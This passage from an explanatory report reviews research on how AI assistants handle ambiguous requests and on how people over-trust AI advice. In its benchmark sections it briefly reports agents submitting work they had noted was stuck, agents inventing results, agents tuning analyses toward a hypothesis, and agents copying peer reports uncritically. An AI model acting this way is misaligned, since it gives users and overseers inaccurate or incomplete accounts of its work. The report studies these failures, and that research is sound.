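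o3's grading is reasonable but imperfect. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess a sample of replies across all six behaviors in the benchmark. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The researchers also acknowledge that a high-scoring model may not suit everyone. An experienced user may know that a request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question.

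More recent models differ widely in how often they ask questions when they work as agents. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. One of GPT-5.2's questions was whether to use the first quarter of the fiscal year or the calendar year, which is one of the ambiguities in the manager's request. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions successfully (3% against 11%), though other differences between the models also affect this comparison.

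### How well models guess unstated requirements

Asking less would matter little if models usually guessed correctly. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. For example, a travel assistant might or might not warn about the weather when someone plans a July trip to China.

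Their figure of 41.1% is the share of cases in which a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which is a high bar. Models reached it in 70.7% of cases for formatting, but in 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the weather warning. A user who looks over a well-formatted answer may therefore see the requirements the model guessed correctly and overlook the ones it missed.

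The guesses also depended on the wording of the rest of the prompt. Success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts as success on a stated one. Success could also change when the model was updated. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. When developers replaced a model, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. A user who has learned to work around the old default may not notice the change.

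Stating everything in advance is not an easy solution, because performance on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as Yang and colleagues put more of them into a prompt. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may cope better with long lists. The requirements came mostly from other people's prompts and a language model's suggestions, and each stayed in the study if at least one of three annotators thought it important, so a particular user might not have wanted some of them.

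### People do not always ask either

It is fairer to compare models with people than with an ideal listener who clears up every ambiguity. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) did this in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, using about 100 recorded conversations from the video game *Minecraft*. One player, the architect, could see a target structure and described it to another, the builder, who had to build it from blocks. The researchers stopped each conversation at selected points and had language models continue it.

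The human players asked 182 clarification questions, but almost none were about ambiguous references such as "that" or "the previous one". They usually guessed. In one case, an architect told the builder to place blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder chose the wrong block. The architect corrected the mistake, and the builder tried again, then asked, "like that?" At the same point, a model asked which of two blocks the architect meant.

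People asked more about the task itself, such as whether they would be repeating a pattern on the other side, while models asked more about references. Prompts and training that encouraged step-by-step reasoning made the models ask more questions, and more relevant ones.

Guessing works well for people in this game because the architect can see each block as the builder places it, and a wrong guess is easy to undo. The manager who reads "Sales grew 3%" can't see what the assistant assumed, so people's willingness to guess in *Minecraft* is a poor argument for silent guessing in a chat window. The evidence is also limited to one game, and a single person judged the relevance of the models' questions.

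### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Programming agents are easier to test than chat assistants, because a researcher can remove a detail from a task and run the finished program to see whether it works. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 tasks, half of them database queries and half changes to existing software. Each task had three to five gaps. For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining quick, or for countries in the Middle East without listing them.

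The agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague gave the missing detail only if a question was about one of the gaps. Many gaps became apparent only after an agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A single round of questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the gaps.

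| Task | Model | Success with all details given | Success when it had to ask | Share of gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
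| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. An agent had to close every gap to succeed, so asking about 61% of the gaps led to success on only 39% of tasks. In most cases about half of the questions were on target, but only 26% of Claude's questions on software tasks were.

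The size of these drops is a poor guide to ordinary programming. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks on which reference models succeeded at most 5% of the time without asking, so a silent guess was almost certain to fail. In everyday work, an agent's default reading will often be right. The last column is more informative. Even in tasks full of important gaps, the agents did not raise most of them on software, and GPT models also failed to do so on database queries.

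A later benchmark, *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested how much agents gain by asking questions. It contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Agents could question a simulated client before starting, but not while writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without questions, 49% with questions, and 75% when given the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap left by the missing details.

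Some of that gain probably comes from details that no one could have guessed, such as the exact input format the software should accept. Under the standard procedure, GPT-6 Astra did best of nine recent models, completing 67% of the tasks. But Li and colleagues explicitly told the agents to clarify important details, so the results show how useful questions can be, not how often these models would ask by default. The simulated client also knew every requirement and was always available, unlike many real clients. Even so, agents sometimes misunderstood it and, depending on the model, later gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements it had fully explained.

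*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often leveled off or declined as agents asked more questions, because the extra replies added irrelevant or unusable information. Users still had to answer every question.

Decision theory also suggests that agents should ask more when a wrong guess could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this with 69 groups of tasks in which agents managed computer systems. The tasks varied in how clearly the instruction identified its target and how much harm an action could cause. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction did not identify it clearly. Signs that an action could have wide effects changed their behavior only slightly, which suggests that they gave the possible damage far too little weight.

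### Carry-over within one conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle details that arrive over several messages. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into short pieces, and a simulated user revealed no more than one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries.

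In one arithmetic problem, the model must work out how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour but two melt every 15 minutes. If the user leaves out the melting at first, the model may answer three hours. When the user then mentions it, the model has to discard that answer and start again, because Jay's net rate is 12 an hour and he needs five hours. Carry-over would occur if the model kept part of its first solution.

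Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instructions in pieces over several messages. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so the drop came from spreading the pieces over several messages. Doing so lowered the models' best results by only 16% but more than doubled the gap between their good and bad runs.

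Models scored lower when they attempted a full answer early in the conversation. On programming and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 out of 100 when the first full attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The experiment did not control when the models answered, so this comparison cannot prove that answering early caused the lower scores.

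Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the simulated user repeated every detail in a single message at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same details as a list with no earlier conversation. The last message contained all the information, so something in the earlier exchange must account for the remaining gap of 14 points. The length of the conversation may have contributed, but the model's own earlier attempts are a likely cause. Laban and colleagues found that answers grew longer with each attempt, and that even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions, as one would expect if the models were patching old solutions instead of starting again.

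The conversations were artificial, since few people reveal a problem one fact at a time. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became much less reliable when the researchers split the instructions across only two messages. The scoring also favored the models in these conversations, because each conversation received the score of its best answer, while a model with complete instructions had only one attempt (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, the conference version of the paper). The simulated user also always supplied the missing details in the end, whereas a manager who doesn't realize that the assistant took "sales" to mean units won't correct it.

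Newer models do a little better. Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In the original study, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

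Researchers disagree about what causes the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what users mean. The paper tests a second model that rewrites the user's messages as complete instructions, based on past interactions, before they reach the assistant. This reduced the loss considerably. But the second model has to fill in what the user left out, so it may make the silent assumption itself unless it shows the user the rewritten instruction.

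### Why models answer instead of asking

Su and Cardie attribute models' silence about ambiguity to training. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of replies, and people may rate a complete answer above a clarifying question. If they do, a model would learn to answer even when it could recognize the ambiguity. Trinh and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks, most of which give an agent the same score whether it guessed correctly or asked to be sure.

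Some evidence fits this explanation. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model for relevant questions, it asked better ones and completed more tasks. *Found in Conversation* (2026) improved a small model's results by training it to wait for more information. The *HumanAgencyBench* results suggest that asking depends on more than general ability, since the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far higher than most models of its time. In 45% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 failed a *HiL-Bench* task, it had noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

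None of this shows that ratings caused the silence, because a reward for asking can change a model's behavior whatever its origin. Another possible cause is that models fail to recognize ambiguity. This better explains the GPT models in *HiL-Bench*, which seldom noticed that anything was missing and proceeded confidently from wrong beliefs. It also fits the models in Su and Cardie's study that could barely tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Both causes probably contribute, to degrees that differ between models. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, to see whether it asked less often afterward while recognizing ambiguity equally well.

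## Repeated runs: how much an answer depends on an unstated reading

Testing single replies can show how often a model leaves an ambiguity unmentioned, but not how much another reading would have changed its answer. Researchers can measure this by running an assistant many times on the same data and question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so different runs may resolve the same ambiguity differently. If the runs return nearly the same number, their choices made little difference. If the numbers fall into separate groups, researchers can compare the code from each run to find the choice that divides them.

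The design comes from studies of human researchers. In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trades in European stock-index futures and the same six hypotheses to test. The teams' estimates varied by about as much as a typical standard error, which reflects how much an estimate might change with a different sample of data. Menkveld and colleagues called this extra uncertainty, which comes from analysts' choices, a "nonstandard error". In an earlier study, 29 teams examined whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Studies like these take a lot of work, an estimated 27 person-years in Menkveld's case.

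### 150 agents and a question about trading volume

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar study with AI agents for $1,558. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code ten years of trades and price quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Of the agents, 100 ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each worked in isolation, because agents in trial runs had been able to read one another's results. Each estimated six annual trends and wrote a report.

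One question was "Did daily trading volume change over time?" Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are defensible, because the fund's price rose so much that more money changed hands even as fewer shares did. For example, if trading went from 100 shares at $10 to 80 shares at $20, volume would fall by 20% in shares but rise by 60% in dollars, from $1,000 to $1,600. The manager's question about sales is ambiguous in the same way, because "sales" can mean units or revenue.

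| Question | Median estimate (% a year) | Interquartile range (points) | Choice that explained the most variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Keeping or dropping minus signs (17%) |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Logarithmic or ordinary scale (88%) |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
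| Volatility within a day | 3.08 | 0.54 | Logarithmic or ordinary scale (21%) |
| Price impact of trades | −10.31 | 10.34 | Which measure to use (62%) |

The interquartile range for volume, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points. That is almost exactly the gap between the agents that used dollars and those that used shares. Within each group the range was only 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares. The median of 5.84% doesn't show that 60 agents found a decline.

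The instructions defined the quoted spread as the difference between the lowest price a seller was asking and the highest price a buyer was offering. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, and the interquartile range was 0.43 points. The instructions also described the realized spread, roughly the profit a dealer keeps on a trade, but did not specify how to average it. Some agents counted every trade equally and others gave large trades more weight, which contributed to a range of 5.28 points.

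Repeated runs reveal a choice only if some runs make it differently. All 150 agents estimated the trends by fitting a line to the data over time, whereas 58% of human teams in Menkveld's study averaged the relative change from one period to the next. The instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice by asking for an average change per year, but their results alone would not have revealed the other common method. The evidence is also limited to one heavily traded fund. The models' training data probably included a good deal about it, which may have narrowed the range of methods they considered.

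### Different models have different defaults

Some of the disagreement came from differences between the two models.

| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured market efficiency by autocorrelation | 87% | 0% |
| Measured volume in dollars | 50% | 80% |
| Counted every trade equally in the realized spread | 79% | 18% |
| Measured price impact trade by trade | 47% | 74% |

The Sonnet and Opus agents differed most sharply on market efficiency. The question's premise was that prices in an efficient market follow a random walk, so past price changes should not help predict later ones. Finance researchers use both autocorrelation, which measures how strongly one price change is related to the next, and the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over longer and shorter periods. Most Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio.

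A later paper, Gao and Xiao's *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), added 35 agents running on two of OpenAI's Codex models. Thirty-four measured volume in shares and one in dollars. Where the question was clear, the two companies' agents agreed closely, and both groups put the trend in the quoted spread at −6.2% a year. But a Codex user who asked about volume would probably have heard that it fell, while an Opus user would probably have heard that it grew.

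A model may also not have a stable default. Opus usually chose dollars, but Sonnet split evenly, so two Sonnet users with the same question had about a 50% chance of getting opposite answers. Interpretive drift on this question is therefore more likely with Opus than with Sonnet, unless Sonnet carries its first choice into later work.

### Why later agreement was not confirmation

After the agents finished, Gao and Xiao had two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, score and comment on each report. The agents then revised their work. The range for volume stayed at 10.69 points, and the ranges for the other questions barely changed.

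In response to the comments, 42% of the agents changed a measure. But each agent received different comments, and about as many volume estimates moved away from the overall median as toward it. The instructions did not specify whether "volume" meant dollars or shares, so the reviewers had no basis for choosing between the two and could judge only whether an agent had carried out its chosen reading well.

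Gao and Xiao next showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact. All 84 agents that already used it kept it, and 58 of the 60 that had used the main alternative switched to it. The range fell from 10.34 points to 2.09.

To measure volume, two of the top reports used dollars, two used shares and one counted the number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure, and the range was again 10.69 points. If the agents had found a good reason to prefer one measure, they should have moved mostly in one direction. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without considering whether a switch made sense.

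The same explanation fits the agreement on price impact. The agents converged because most of the examples used one measure, so their agreement is not evidence that the measure was better. AI reviewers had chosen the examples, and they tended to give higher scores to reports that used the more common measures. Similarly, when a user shows one assistant's answer to another for a second opinion, the second assistant may adopt the first one's reading.

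### Whether agents vary more or less than people

Gao and Xiao suggest that disagreement among agents sets a lower bound on disagreement among people. They reason that any choice that divides copies of the same model would also divide people, who differ in training and habits too. But they had no human answers to most of their questions.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, gave GPT-5.2 the six hypotheses from Menkveld's original study. The data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of them, and the researchers ran the code on their own computers. They compared the estimates from 158 runs with those of the 164 human teams. They also matched each analysis to the closest combination in a fixed list of common choices, then compared the results those combinations gave.

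| Interquartile range (points) | GPT-5.2, reported | People, reported | GPT-5.2, matched | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 4.2 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 28.2 |
| Realized spread | 8.4 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 354.1 |
| Clients' share of volume | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Clients' realized spread | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 15.4 |
| Clients' use of market orders | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 4.5 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 60,228.4 |

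Huang and colleagues conclude that AI estimates vary less than human ones. That holds for all six questions in the matched results, but for only three in the estimates the model and the teams reported. In the reported estimates, GPT-5.2 varied more than people on two questions, which is evidence against treating disagreement among agents as a lower bound on disagreement among people. On the market-order question, its range fell from 4.1 points to zero after matching, so most of the variation must have come from something outside the list of choices, possibly including coding mistakes.

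Some of the human variation is also a poor standard for comparison. Menkveld, in a blog post also titled *AI "Errors"*, notes that the matched human estimates included declines beyond 100,000% a year. These came largely from teams that averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year, which can severely bias the result. GPT-5.2 avoided this method, so its narrower range was an improvement in this respect.

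A choice like the one between dollars and shares also arose when GPT-5.2 estimated clients' share of volume. In 51% of its runs it measured volume in euros, and in 49% it counted contracts, while 70% of people counted contracts. The choice hardly mattered this time, and at least 80% of the GPT-5.2 runs put the trend at −3.7% a year. This is probably because price affects both the clients' volume and the total, so it mostly cancels when one is divided by the other. An even split between readings therefore does not by itself show that an answer is fragile.

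Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found wide disagreement even after telling agents which quantity to estimate. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one about soccer referees. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for problems such as invented results, but agents still reached opposite conclusions in the rest. Some estimated that people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely, while others estimated a less close match. The agents had adjusted for different factors and combined different election years.

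Bertran and colleagues describe this variation as similar to that among human teams, while Huang and colleagues emphasize that AI varies less than human teams do. The studies' designs explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues used one model with one set of instructions, whereas Bertran and colleagues used four models and five sets of instructions, some of which told the agent to look for support for the hypothesis. Some variation remains even when the model and instructions stay the same. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that six models could each give different results on one data-analysis task when rerun with the same settings.

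### How a user's expectations affect the choice

Users often reveal what answer they expect. In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often agents supported it, while telling them to search for supporting evidence changed it much more. The share of analyses backing the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under instructions to search most aggressively for support than under the most skeptical instructions.

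Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a stronger effect of belief alone in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave Claude agents a short statement for or against the view that immigration increases support for the welfare state, and told them to analyze the data rigorously. The average gap between the two groups' estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views on immigration. A smaller gap appeared when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, so the agents' choices must have produced it.

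The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in their first round of analysis. Each agent then used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and after 100 attempts it selected one to report. The gap between the groups grew with each round and again at the final selection. The 100 required attempts may explain why belief mattered more than in Bertran's study, where agents chose how much to explore. A manager who mentions having had a great year and asks for one sales figure gives an assistant much less room to search, but a long research task could allow more.

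### What the agents' reports disclose

Gao and Xiao told every agent to name its measure, explain it briefly and give the formula. The agents therefore stated their choice between dollars and shares, and the experiment cannot show how often they would otherwise have left it unstated. They also don't count how many agents warned that another measure would give the opposite answer.

Naming the measure does not warn the reader that another measure could give a different answer. Someone who reads that dollar volume grew by 6.1% a year knows what the agent measured, and can ask for shares instead if that is what they meant. But a reader with no preference has no reason to suspect that the number of shares fell. The standard error does not help, because it is calculated for a single choice of measure. On four of the six questions, the interquartile range across agents was more than three times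 the typical standard error, and on one it was about 15 times.

Naming a measure may also leave open a choice that changes the result. Among the Claude agents that used autocorrelation to measure market efficiency, some kept its sign and others used only its size. The median trend was −0.6% a year for agents that kept the sign and +1.6% for those that used only the size. Readers of a report that mentioned only "autocorrelation" could not have told which version was used.

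In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) measured disclosure more directly by comparing agents' code with their written reports. They examined 204 of the soccer analyses from Bertran's study, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with analyses by 19 of the original human teams. They called a decision "silent" if it appeared in the code but not in the report. Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, although Bertran's standard instructions required agents to document every methodological choice. An assistant without that instruction might well leave out more.

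Readers of the reports alone would miss more than this. Balaji and colleagues' system, working only from the text, recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. These figures are uncertain, because the share of silent decisions roughly doubled when the researchers used a different model to compare code with text, and they don't know which model was more accurate. The figures also count trivial and important decisions equally, so they don't show how many omissions could have changed a conclusion.

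Expert review does not solve the problem. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers summaries with about as much detail on methods as a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. For 78% of a sample of 40, most of the human experts who read the summary passed the analysis. Analyses from both sides of each question passed at similar rates. Reviewers could judge whether an agent's choices were reasonable, but they could not tell from a single summary that other reasonable choices led to the opposite conclusion.

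Published research by humans has the same weakness. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the alternative choices behind ten studies from a management journal, discard the invalid ones and run 1,755 combinations of the rest. The published papers often included little or no discussion of the choices most able to overturn their results. Five papers also contained explicit reassurances that their own data did not support. One reported similar results after excluding some of the treated groups, but excluding them reduced the effect to about zero. These assessments involve judgment, and when a model from another company repeated them, it reached the same overall verdict on only six of the ten papers.

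Someone who asks a question once sees none of this variation unless the interface shows several analyses side by side, as some interfaces tested in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) do. Asking again may not reveal it. If Codex chooses dollars once in 35 runs, there is about a 75% chance that ten runs in a row will all use shares. In fifty runs on market efficiency, Opus never produced an autocorrelation. Comparing models would have exposed both splits, but comparing Sonnet and Opus would still have missed the relative-change method that most human teams used.

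## Experiments on judgment: anchoring and automation bias

The harm from a silent assumption depends partly on *q*, the probability that the user notices a wrong reading. Researchers have measured something close to *q* by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording how often they accept it and how much their own answers change.

### How researchers measure the pull of advice

In a classic anchoring experiment, two groups see different arbitrary numbers and then estimate the same quantity. Jason Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, describes a famous version from 1974. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman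 proposed in 1995, divides the gap between the groups' median estimates by the gap between the anchors:

Anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

When people make their own estimate before they see any advice, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

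If the manager guesses that sales grew 1%, reads "3%" and settles on 2%, the weight is (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, although 0.5 would generally be rational for good advice independent of their own estimate. The measure fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. It also can't show whether changing the estimate was a mistake. If sales really grew 3%, the manager should have settled on 3%.

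Measuring automation bias requires a known right answer. Researchers compare people's accuracy with wrong advice to their accuracy with no advice or with correct advice, and the choice of comparison can greatly change the size of the measured effect. Suppose people get 50% of questions right alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 10 points, but a study without an unaided group would report a gap of 40 points, 30 of which come from the benefit of correct advice. A stricter measure counts only "negative consultations", in which someone who was right alone switches to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

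### Physicians with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

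Physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with unmodified advice and 73.3% with planted errors, a statistically adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages appear to cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in reasoning scores on those cases was closer to 28 points. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the second group may have scored lower partly because it received less help, not only because the errors misled it. The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, only that it did not make physicians immune to the errors.

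Experience seems to offer some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

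Evidence from ordinary care is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians had help from a chatbot called PreA. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of physicians without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the chatbot's output, but it does not rule out influence in individual cases, since two sets of notes can look alike overall even if the chatbot changed some patients' diagnoses.

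### Anchoring without a changed decision

Rosbach's team measured anchoring and automation bias in the same people. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The researchers used a working model and did not alter its output, so any errors were the model's own. For half of the images in each round, participants had only ten seconds per image.

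The researchers counted automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumor cells, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Suppose the true figure is 20%, a pathologist estimates 18% and the AI estimates 40%. If the pathologist moves to 24%, the weight of advice is 0.27, but the sample is still correctly classified as below the threshold, so this is only anchoring. A move to 30% would also count as automation bias, because it would change a correct classification to a wrong one.

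Rosbach and colleagues found automation bias, in which wrong AI advice overturned a pathologist's correct classification, in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate must be higher among cases where a correct pathologist received wrong advice, because the 560 also include cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong from the start. Correct advice fixed a wrong classification in only 29 assessments. Yet the AI made estimates more accurate on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. An assistant can therefore improve someone's estimates overall while causing more wrong decisions than it prevents at a particular cutoff.

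Anchoring was more widespread. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's earlier one, and 0.30 when it was further away. The pathologists could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still influenced their estimates.

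Time pressure raised the weight participants gave the AI from 0.41 to 0.48. It did not make automation bias more frequent, but when the bias occurred, estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

The weights probably overstate how much the advice changed people's estimates. A pathologist who looks again after two weeks may come closer to the truth without the AI's help, and when the AI is also close to the truth, that improvement looks like movement toward its advice. This may also explain part of the difference between good and bad advice. No control group repeated the task without the AI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

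### Wrong answers in ordinary reasoning

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people that used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on that test has an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

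Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o within the survey. On randomly selected questions, hidden instructions made it give the intuitive but wrong answer with a short, confident explanation. Such mistakes are harder to catch than random ones because they match what many people would have thought anyway. Default readings may be hard to catch for the same reason, since an assistant's reading of "sales" is likely to be one that many people would find natural.

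| Experiment | No assistant | Correct advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 points higher with correct advice available and 14 points lower with wrong advice. Participants used the chat on only slightly more than half of the questions, and these averages include people who never opened it. Those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. They rejected about one wrong answer in five, which happens to match the made-up value of *q* for a silent assistant in the sales example.

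Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. An effect like this could make an assistant's unstated interpretation harder to catch, because a user who feels sure has less reason to check it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in one experiment without extra money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no AI advice and 1% of the time when they had it. With money at stake, the second figure rose only to 7%. Someone who would have said "I don't know" about last year's sales might then have asked what "sales" meant, but has less reason to ask once the AI has supplied an answer.

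### What incentives and feedback change

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. Those who consulted the assistant rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without incentives or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so the treatment made people more selective about which advice they followed.

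Even with incentives and feedback, wrong advice left people about 19 points less accurate than working alone, compared with about 12 points without them. Each person's accuracy when working alone was measured with a single question, so the figures are too imprecise to show that the harm grew. They do show that people who try harder can still lose a good deal of accuracy by consulting a wrong assistant. In the sales example, raising *q* to 0.42 would reduce a silent guess's expected loss from 2.49 to about 1.9, which is still almost twice the loss from asking a question.

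Because participants received money and feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied only the feedback. Their participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that argued for one of two answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

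With feedback after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded people 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, respectively. People could not tell from the conversations alone that an assistant had been wrong four times in a row. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as a good assistant proved itself.

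Unstated readings rarely produce such evidence. Nobody tells the manager that the assistant took "sales" to mean units. If finance misses its revenue target a year later, people will probably blame the market before they suspect a word in the annual report. The conditions without feedback in these experiments are therefore the closest to everyday use.

### When an assistant reduces a bias

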